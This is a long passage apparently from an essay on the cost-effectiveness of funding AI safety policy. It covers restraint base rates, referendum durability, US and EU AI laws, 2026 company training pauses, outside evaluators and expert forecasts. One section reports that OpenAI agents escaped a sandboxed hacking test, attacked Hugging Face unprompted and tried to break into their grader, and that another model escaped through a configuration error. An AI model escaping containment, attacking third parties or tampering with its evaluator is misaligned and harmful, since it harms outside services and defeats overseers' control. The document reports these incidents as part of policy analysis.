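AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have gained substantially from a technology but held back because of harm to others. This is a sensible way to find out what makes restraint possible, but it can't show how often restraint works because it leaves out cases in which people gave in.

The examples also need more checking. Maas lists about 160 candidates and says many need much further analysis. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers as investigated cases. It lists CFCs, various weapons and human genetic engineering as plausible but uninvestigated. Maas includes the early electric car, which he says lost to petrol cars partly because drivers thought petrol cars were more masculine. Poor batteries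 are a simpler explanation, and if they were the main reason, the electric car's failure was not a case of restraint.

Forgetting biases the record in the other direction. Most people know about the hydrogen bomb, but few know that its co-inventor, Edward Teller, also planned a never-built bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas argues that historians easily overlook such projects or assume that they were never feasible. Mistaken beliefs can also hold a technology back. English investors ignored mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Beliefs about what is inevitable may also influence what people do. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who say that influential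 people's belief in technological determinism has consequences even if the theory is false.

Even a complete list would give different success rates depending on what one counted. If states considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and nine states have the bomb, restraint succeeded in about 71% to 76% of cases. If one counts only whether the world avoided nuclear weapons altogether, there is a single case, and restraint failed. The first measure is more relevant to a danger that grows with the number of countries involved, and the second to an AI system that could cause a global catastrophe by itself.

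### How long political victories last

A campaign's victory can also be reversed. People who estimate the value of such campaigns have often assumed that a win keeps a policy in place for only about five extra years, because someone would otherwise have passed it later or will soon repeal it. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff has tested this assumption using more than 800 policies put to a vote in close US state referendums since 1900.

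He looked only at votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, which is usually 50%. A proposal that gets 50.5% of the vote is probably much like one that gets 49.5%, so which one becomes law is largely a matter of luck. If the narrow winners are in force more often than the narrow losers decades later, the likely reason is that they passed. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

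A hundred years after the vote, just under 80% of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40% of the narrow losers, which had passed at a later attempt. Winning the original vote therefore raised a policy's chance of being in force by about 40 percentage points. The gap narrowed mostly in the first few decades. Freitas-Groff concludes that a win probably adds at least 100 years to a policy's time in force on average, though this estimate partly relies on extending the trend beyond his data. He found no sign that voters came to like the policies more. The explanation that best fits his data is that people stop paying attention once the vote is over, so the result stands whether the policy passed or failed.

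Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, report a result compatible with his, although they conclude that voters often reverse an initial defeat. They used the same design on local votes to preserve land, drawn from 1,640 referendums held in 1,031 US municipalities between 1988 and 2012. Places that narrowly rejected a first proposal later passed about 0.28 more referendums than places that narrowly accepted one, and second attempts succeeded about half the time. That is only about 28 extra victories for every 100 narrow defeats, so most of the original difference remained, at least during the period they studied.

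Laws on AI may be less durable. Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in smaller samples of national legislation and foreign referendums, but bills that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. Winning the first time matters less when legislators can bargain over the details, as they can with most rules for AI companies. He also guesses that company policies persist less than laws. Badly designed laws persist too, and his study measures whether a policy is in force, not whether it still works. A rule for AI systems above a certain size could stay in force long after smaller systems had become just as dangerous.

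If transformative AI arrives within 20 years, a law needs to be in force and still effective when the dangerous systems appear, but it doesn't need to last a century. Passing it a few years earlier could then be as valuable as a permanent change, which is another reason the concession about dates is important.

### From a base rate to a dollar

The selection problems prevent a reliable, precise estimate of how often restraint succeeds, but the record is strong enough to rule out near-certainty that it always fails. A sceptic who is 99.9% sure that money spent on AI policy achieves nothing has to explain why AI differs from CFCs and from the nuclear programmes that governments abandoned. AI's value to companies and armies is a good reason to expect success less often, but it doesn't justify odds of a thousand to one against.

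But a base rate measures how often restraint succeeded, while a donor needs to know how much more often it would have succeeded with extra effort. Suppose a quarter of past attempts worked. Those may have been the cases in which substitutes were cheap and governments would have acted without any campaign, so further donations would have achieved nothing. The base rate would also be 25% if campaigners had narrowly won each of those cases and a little more money would have rescued several of the failures.

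A few cases do suggest that small groups can matter. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering, which includes reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Yet small advocacy groups stopped experiments with it, and *Efficacy of AI Activism* also credits protests with helping to cause such cancellations. Individual scientists had influence too. Research on geoengineering was largely taboo until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. But AI already has a huge research community, with thousands of people whose careers depend on it, so it is too late to discourage the whole field at that early stage.

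The referendum study provides one of the numbers needed to estimate a campaign's value. Suppose that spending $10 million would raise the chance of passing an AI law by five percentage points, that passing the law would make it 40 points more likely to be in force when dangerous systems arrive, and that the law would then prevent 1% of AI catastrophes. The campaign would avert 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.02%, of catastrophes. If larger sums worked equally well, that would be 2% per $1 billion, twice the rate that Greaves and MacAskill assume. If the campaign raised the chance of passage by only a tenth of a point, the rate would be 0.04%. Freitas-Groff's evidence supports the 40 points, with the reservations above, but the five points depend on the campaign and the 1% depends on the law.

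## Attempts to steer AI since 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading company stopped. In the second half of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held back training of advanced models, although no law required it. Donors need to know how much credit campaigners deserve for that change.

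Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a slowdown made little sense in 2023. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he thinks researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. If he is right, the letter failed partly because it came too early.

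In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. By then Californian legislators had copied the threshold into a bill, and the state still uses it.

### Laws in the United States and Europe

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in February 2024 with support from the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom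 vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them.

Newsom then asked a group of academics to propose better rules. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, partly on their report, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Large developers must now publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. The law does not require an annual audit or the ability to shut a model down. Freitas-Groff found the same pattern in Congress, where failed bills often pass later in a weaker form.

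New York's RAISE Act also became weaker before it became law. The legislature's version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fines by 90%. Illinois's SB 315 restores the annual audit, one of the duties that California dropped.

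| Law | Status | Main duties for developers of the largest models | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Safety plan, shutdown ability, annual audit | 10% of the computing cost of training, 30% for repeat violations |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published framework, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to SB 53, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, $3 million for repeat violations |
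| EU AI Act | Enforceable against these developers since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 is binding, but it mostly holds companies to promises they write themselves. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for the law alongside its own safety policy. He concludes that companies will, if necessary, submit one document to the state and keep another for real use. The fines are also tiny for companies this large. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). That is about 81,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation. Stronger pressure probably comes from publicity and from plaintiffs who can show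 a court that a company broke its published promise.

The European Union has more powerful tools. Its AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. The Commission can demand documents, test a model and order a company to withdraw it. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion. The EU has postponed separate duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. Those delays matter to people whom such software treats unfairly, but the rules most relevant to catastrophic risk took effect on time.

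The European Union almost didn't adopt rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, had none. The Future of Life Institute asked for them that year, but they gained wide support only after ChatGPT appeared. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy still wanted to leave these models to self-regulation, while the European Parliament insisted on binding rules. A modest amount of advocacy could have mattered in such a close negotiation, though ChatGPT's success probably mattered more.

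In 2025 Republicans in the US Congress also tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws. The Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1, after objections from governors, child-safety groups and conservative activists as well as people worried about catastrophe. This was a large victory for AI safety campaigners, but they were only part of the coalition, which might have won without them. The campaigners also have well-funded opponents. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter regulation.

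### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The agents were running without their usual safeguards and reached the internet through a software flaw. They also tried to break into the program that graded them. The damage was small and no one was hurt, but the agents had attacked the site without being told to.

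OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking ability. That level comes from the Preparedness Framework, a policy OpenAI first published in 2023. A threshold written years earlier therefore helped lead to the pause, although OpenAI wrote the threshold and can change it.

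A research model escaped again in September, this time by exploiting a configuration error during training, and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents look for ways out, and they found previously unknown flaws in almost every service that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI fixed the flaws and decided to train its frontier models without any internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

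An eleven-day pause is trivial if the aim is to give society more time to prepare. The ban on internet access matters more because it outlasts the pause, though only until OpenAI believes it has adequate safeguards. OpenAI would probably have done much of this without outside pressure. It had already told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and another break-in could have driven away customers and led to lawsuits.

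Anthropic's case is harder to explain as self-protection. In its 2023 safety policy, the company promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but in February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that lacked the pledge. Nine months later it delayed a training run anyway. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. It will wait longer if its safety and security work is not good enough by then. Smaller research projects continue.

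Amodei says no incident caused the delay in training a new model. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that the delay freed staff for safety and monitoring and helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving the models to work such as security and safety, and is moving over 100 more. The announcement came 11 days after the company's record share listing. That timing could mean Anthropic accepted a setback in front of new investors, or that it waited until it had their money.

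A six-week delay is small compared with the recent acceleration at Anthropic. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, studied the company for 11 weeks. Its main estimate is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR attributes most of the acceleration to help from AI. At that rate, Anthropic could stop all its research for six weeks of the year and still make the progress that used to take about 20 months.

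Anthropic is also testing a limit on how quickly new models help to build their successors. For 14 days after a frontier model finishes training, researchers will not use it to make the next generation more capable, though they may use it for safety work if they judge it safe. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. At that rate, a 14-day wait would delay each model's contribution only slightly, but by the end of a 90-day wait one or two newer models would already exist. The longer wait would break the cycle of self-improvement much more effectively, but no company has volunteered for it.

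### Letting outsiders in

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei compared the evaluators to bank supervisors from the government, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed only to the first step, since the others depend on other companies and governments.

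Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had started work under these terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. They may publish without Anthropic's approval, though the company can remove customer data, legally privileged material and some details of its models' design. OpenAI made a similar commitment. thezvi praises both companies for their commitments but says neither has delivered the full access it promised, because each has trade secrets to protect.

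Two reports that METR published on 5 November show what evaluators can learn from a company's internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Outsiders could not have reached that judgement from published information. Evaluators can publish a warning, but they have no power to stop a training run.

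Readers cannot fully check METR's conclusions either. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. This defense is convenient for Anthropic, but it may also be correct, since safety research can speed up the AI development it studies.

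McCandlish adds that this project began earlier in the year, well before the promise of employee-like access and separately from it. The reports would therefore probably have appeared without Amodei's essay. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although companies let it use their models for free. Donors had therefore funded an organisation that already had years of experience when a company wanted to give outside evaluators access. Without METR, Anthropic could have relied on the consultancy Accenture, another of its evaluators. A consultancy that sells services to the industry might have been slower to publish an awkward finding.

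### The White House and Beijing

Trump's government has mostly declined to regulate AI. In June 2026 it set up a voluntary scheme for examining advanced models before release, apparently in response to the risk of hacking. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as one page long. The companies agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check that monitoring, hire an external auditor and have a board committee review the results.

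The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), and Trump called it "morally binding". The companies agreed on dates later, at a meeting in December. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Each company chooses its own auditor, and the standards are internal.

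The accord might still bind the companies indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into several AI developers after the summer's break-ins, and it can act against companies that deceive the public. A signatory could face a case under existing law if it falsely claims to have an audit, but probably not if it has a weak audit and says so. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that large companies may use safety concerns to obtain rules that keep out competitors. That suspicion applies to Anthropic's proposals as much as to anyone else's, though a rule that benefits established companies can still be a good one.

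Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) asks Congress for a law much firmer than the accord. Developers at or near the frontier would have to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or releasing it. Government-approved auditors would test models, and officials could block the training or use of a system that posed an unacceptable risk or fell short of the safety standard for its abilities. The law would also require embedded evaluators and the 60-to-90-day wait. Amodei wants states to keep the right to pass stricter laws, and he rejects a complete halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. Within hours, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how far AI systems may surpass human intelligence.

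OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the September call to slow down. Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Trump opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he also says people have to watch it carefully. Some members of Congress want far stricter limits than Amodei does. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence.

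The United States and China agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI and to create a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that China's uses "AI" where the US version uses "SI". Neither statement limits what anyone may build. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said before the November meeting in Shenzhen that the two sides would also share ways of testing advanced models and try to keep human judgement in control.

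After that meeting Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement included the agreement. Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the two countries could already make this kind of agreement before the break-ins of 2026. An incident channel could still help. If an AI system escaped from one country and attacked the other, a direct call might keep leaders from mistaking the attack for a deliberate one.

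### Campaigns or accidents?

The order of events helps to separate the effects of campaigning from those of accidents. The European rules, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all passed before the attack on Hugging Face, so it cannot have caused them. They followed years of advocacy, and at least one passed only after an earlier version had failed. They are also the measures with legal force, but in the United States they mainly require companies to disclose what they do, and they have not visibly slowed anyone.

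The pauses came after the attack, and the people who ordered them name it as a reason. Amodei says he called for a slower pace because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and because of the attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also links to an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", but does not list it among his reasons. A sceptic can fairly conclude that fear of an accident brought about the pauses within weeks, after three years of petitions had failed to do so.

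Earlier work influenced how companies responded to that fear. OpenAI already had a threshold for dangerous hacking skills, and Anthropic already worked with METR, which had helped popularise threshold-based safety policies in 2023. Without this earlier work, companies might have fixed the particular flaw and carried on. They might also have invented something similar within months, since a threshold is a simple idea and Anthropic had commercial reasons to reassure its new shareholders.

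Amodei describes another way one company's choices can spread, which he calls a race to the top. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to say so to the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take an interest in the practice. The spread of outside evaluation fits his account, since OpenAI followed Anthropic's commitment and the accord called for external auditors at all six companies. thezvi objects that by staying at the front, Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build more powerful systems sooner. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed gives this objection some support. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field but believes his company's record justifies the strategy.

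Anthropic's February policy removed a promise to pause when keeping it looked likely to hurt the company, but in November it delayed a major training run when nothing required it to. This suggests that written pledges are a poor guide to what a company will do. Donors should therefore give voluntary promises less weight than actions, and give both less weight than laws, which a company's next chief executive cannot withdraw.

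### Putting a price on influence

To estimate how cost-effective a campaign for one of these outcomes was, an evaluator would need to know what it cost and how much it changed the odds. Charities and political groups publish some of their spending, but the change in the odds is much harder to find. Freitas-Groff could isolate the effect of winning a referendum because he had hundreds of close votes to compare. The veto of SB 1047 and one company's training delay in November were single events, so an evaluator has to ask the people involved what they would have done without the campaign, and they may not know. Campaigners and funders also have an interest in claiming credit, while politicians and executives prefer to say that they made up their own minds.

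Even so, a donor can calculate how much influence the money would need to match bednets, which save a life for $4,000. If a one-year delay would lower the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points, as in the earlier example, a six-week slowdown across the whole industry would lower it by about 0.023 points and save about 1.8 million lives in expectation. Suppose donors had spent $100 million on the evaluators, drafts and campaigns that preceded the slowdown. The cost per life saved would equal that of bednets if their money accounted for about 1.4% of the delay.

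That is a low bar, but the whole industry did not slow by six weeks. If Anthropic's decision delayed the frontier by only two days because its rivals carried on, donors would need to be responsible for 28% of that decision. Few people who have read Amodei's explanation would give them that much credit. The calculation also leaves out any good that AI would have done during the delay.

The case for funding policy work now depends more on future accidents than on the most recent one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an incident in the next few years leads Congress to pass a serious AI law, and that the law would prevent 1.5% of AI catastrophes if a well-prepared proposal were available, instead of 1%. Preparing the proposal then averts 0.15% of catastrophes in expectation. If the work costs $10 million, and there is a 90% chance that somebody else would have produced an equally good proposal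 in time, the donor's contribution falls to 0.015%. If larger sums worked equally well, $1 billion would avert 1.5%, which is somewhat better than the rate that Greaves and MacAskill assume. Amodei has now published a detailed outline, which makes it more likely that somebody else will have a proposal ready and so lowers the value of funding a similar one.

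## What researchers, forecasters and donors judge

Nobody can observe how much the next dollar would lower the risk from AI, so donors often rely on the judgement of people who know the field. Researchers have mostly asked those people how dangerous AI is or how high a priority it should be, and have seldom asked what extra effort would change.

### Who puts AI first

Members of the effective altruism movement rank AI first among causes, but only narrowly. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss (2025) analysed ratings from about 1,850 people on a five-step scale from no resources to "top priority". AI risk was a top priority for 35%, global health and poverty for 30%, animal welfare for 21%, and protection against pandemics and biological weapons for 15%. About 70% gave AI risk one of the two highest ratings, and about 70% did the same for global health and poverty.

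Respondents also divided the movement's resources between broad groups of causes. On average, they gave about 37% to near-term work for humans, 35% to longtermist causes (including global catastrophic risks) and 24% to near-term work for animals. Even if the whole longtermist share went to AI, AI would get only about a third of the total. These averages support making AI one of the largest causes, but not giving it nearly everything. They are also weak evidence of where respondents would send the next dollar. Someone who thinks AI should get a third of the money, but believes it already gets half, would want the next dollar to go elsewhere.

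People who described themselves as highly engaged in the movement gave longtermist causes 38.9%, compared with 29.7% from the less engaged. They may have been persuaded by arguments that newcomers haven't heard, or people who disagree may lose interest and leave. The ranking partly reflects who joined. In *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, another report in the series, 31.5% of respondents thought they would probably not have got involved if the movement had neglected the causes they cared about most.

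AI's rating has risen steadily since the survey began in 2015. Longtermists rate AI higher than others do, but growing support for longtermism can't explain the recent rise, because average agreement that effects on the very long-term future matter most fell slightly between 2022 and 2024.

The American public ranks causes very differently. In early 2025 Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 US adults on their support for donations to ten causes, using a scale from −3 to +3. Cancer research scored 2.4 and mental health 2.2. AI risk and nuclear weapons tied for last at 1.1, which is still mildly favourable.

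Many members of the same public accept that AI is dangerous. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Another 26% disagreed, most often on the grounds that other problems matter more, particularly climate change. In an April 2023 poll of 2,444 US adults by Rethink Priorities, only about 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) notes that the public broadly favours strong AI regulation but ranks the issue low compared with others. Campaigners for an AI law can therefore expect sympathy from voters, but politicians who ignore the campaigners may lose few votes.

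During the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), users voted on the claim that, on the margin, reducing the chance of extinction is better than improving futures in which humanity survives. The vote doesn't show how users ranked AI against other causes, because work to prevent AI takeover could count towards either side. The organiser advised people to agree if they valued that work mainly for preventing extinction, and to disagree if they valued it for another reason, such as keeping humans in democratic control.

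### How large the danger is, and how soon it may come

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who published at leading machine-learning conferences several times since 2016. In 2023 it received answers from 2,778 of them. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and about 70% thought AI safety research deserved more priority than it had. The latter view is close to a judgement about where additional money should go, but respondents did not have to say which other work should receive less.

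AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that small changes in a question's wording can change the answers a lot. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. For automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116, although a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job.

The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of specialists, including AI scientists and economists, and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Over the nine months to spring 2026, both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

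Experts and superforecasters disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters exchanged arguments before giving their final answers. Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute, reports that the experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The institute later brought together 22 people who already disagreed about the risk. The worried group, all of them experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

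This difference is enough to reverse a donor's decision. The table follows Greaves and MacAskill in assuming that $1 billion averts 1% of catastrophes. It also assumes that a catastrophe kills all 8 billion people alive and that future people don't count.

| Whose estimate | Risk by 2100 | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Worried experts | 20% | $63 |
| Tournament experts | 3% | $420 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.38% | $3,300 |
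| Sceptics | 0.12% | $10,400 |

Saving a life with bednets costs $4,000, which is much more than AI work costs per life on the worried experts' estimate, but less than it costs on the sceptics'. For a donor who counts 10¹⁴ future people, AI work costs less than a dollar per life even on the sceptics' estimate.

Donors can't use past accuracy to decide whether to trust the experts or the superforecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had been resolved, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well overall. Skill at such questions also may not carry over to forecasting extinction by 2100.

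### What $10 million would buy

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, came closer to asking about extra money. They invited 515 researchers to rate areas of technical work on AI reliability and security, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose areas that matched their expertise from a list of 105 and rated each from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. For importance, they rated their agreement that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they rated whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

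| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether AI can help make weapons of mass destruction | 4.67 | 4.33 |
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 |
| Securing the supply chain for AI software and hardware | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 |
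| Preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's systems | 4.00 | 2.75 |

Tests and monitoring scored well on both importance and tractability. Several kinds of security work scored high on importance but low on tractability, which O'Brien and colleagues attribute to a need for larger programmes lasting several years. The low scores therefore mean that $10 million is too little, not that the work is hopeless. Theoretical research on why training works as it does came near the bottom of the combined ranking.

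The ranking within the top group means little, because only three or four people rated most of the leading areas. Respondents may also have favoured their own fields, since O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly people who had written important papers in each area. Of 53 respondents, 52 found at least one area both important and tractable, but people who thought the whole field hopeless would probably not have written those papers.

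The importance rating assumes that researchers solve an area's core problems, but the tractability rating requires only measurable progress. An area could therefore get a 5 for tractability even if spending $10 million on it would leave the danger almost unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues multiply the two ratings to score each area's promise, with a maximum of 25. These scores can't show that one area is a thousand times better than another, or that work in an area does harm. One respondent worried that the top-ranked area, forecasting new abilities, would help developers make AI more capable.

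Funding for AI safety has grown several times over since the survey, and automated researchers have begun to find fixes for failures that are well measured. The next $10 million may now buy less progress in the popular areas than the respondents expected.

### Forecasts with and without a policy

Conditional forecasts estimate tractability more directly. Forecasters give the probability of a disaster if governments or companies adopt a policy, and the probability if they don't. The difference between the two is an estimate of how much the policy would help. A donor can multiply that difference by how much her money would raise the chance of adoption.

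In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a version of this method with 272 AI experts in late 2025. Participants in this Delphi study answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. They estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, first under current practices and then if organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

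| Risk | Current practices | With extra efforts | Proportional cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |

These experts clearly think people have some control over the danger. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction, and measures that prevent such a catastrophe may not prevent extinction. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the extra efforts vague and accept that experts may have imagined different policies. They also warn that estimates for the largest risks may have fallen most simply because they started higher. The estimates fell by fairly similar proportions, as they would if many experts had roughly halved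 their first answers.

Nobody estimated how much the efforts would cost either. If halving the risk from misaligned AI cost $50 billion, the average effect would match Greaves and MacAskill's 1% per $1 billion. If it cost $5 trillion, the average effect would be a hundred times smaller.

The Forecasting Research Institute studied much more specific policies in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, or 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. If, in that scenario, AI companies guarded against jailbreaks and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%. By these estimates,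 the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

If the epidemic killed 100,000 people, that fall of 0.85 percentage points would save 850 lives a year in expectation. A campaign that made the safeguards one percentage point more likely would save 8.5 lives a year, and bednets could save as many for only $34,000. For an epidemic that killed 10 million, the figure would be $3.4 million. Some of the credit belongs to pandemic prevention, since DNA screening would be useful even without AI.

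Conditional forecasts don't always measure a policy's effect. Governments may be most likely to pass a strict law after a frightening accident, so worlds with the law could be more dangerous than worlds without it. That would make the law look less useful than it is. Or the governments that pass it may be more careful in other ways, which would make it look more useful than it is. It is better to ask forecasters to imagine two worlds that are identical until one adopts the policy.

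Metaculus, a forecasting platform, held a workshop of about 20 people in 2023. Some of its questions were about how likely a policy was to be adopted if a warning incident occurred, and others were about how likely a more dangerous development was if the policy existed. A donor who funds proposals so that they are ready for the next accident needs both estimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives forecasts conditional on the speed of AI progress rather than on a policy. The median expert on its panel put the chance that an AI-caused catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If speed alone explained the difference, shifting one percentage point of probability from the rapid scenario to the slow one would save at least 640,000 lives in expectation. A campaign that achieved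 this for less than about $2.6 billion would cost less per life saved than bednets.

But if progress is slow because advanced AI is hard to build, the world could be safer for reasons that a law can't reproduce. Some restrictions may also come without a donor's help. The same experts gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds.

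### Danger or influence?

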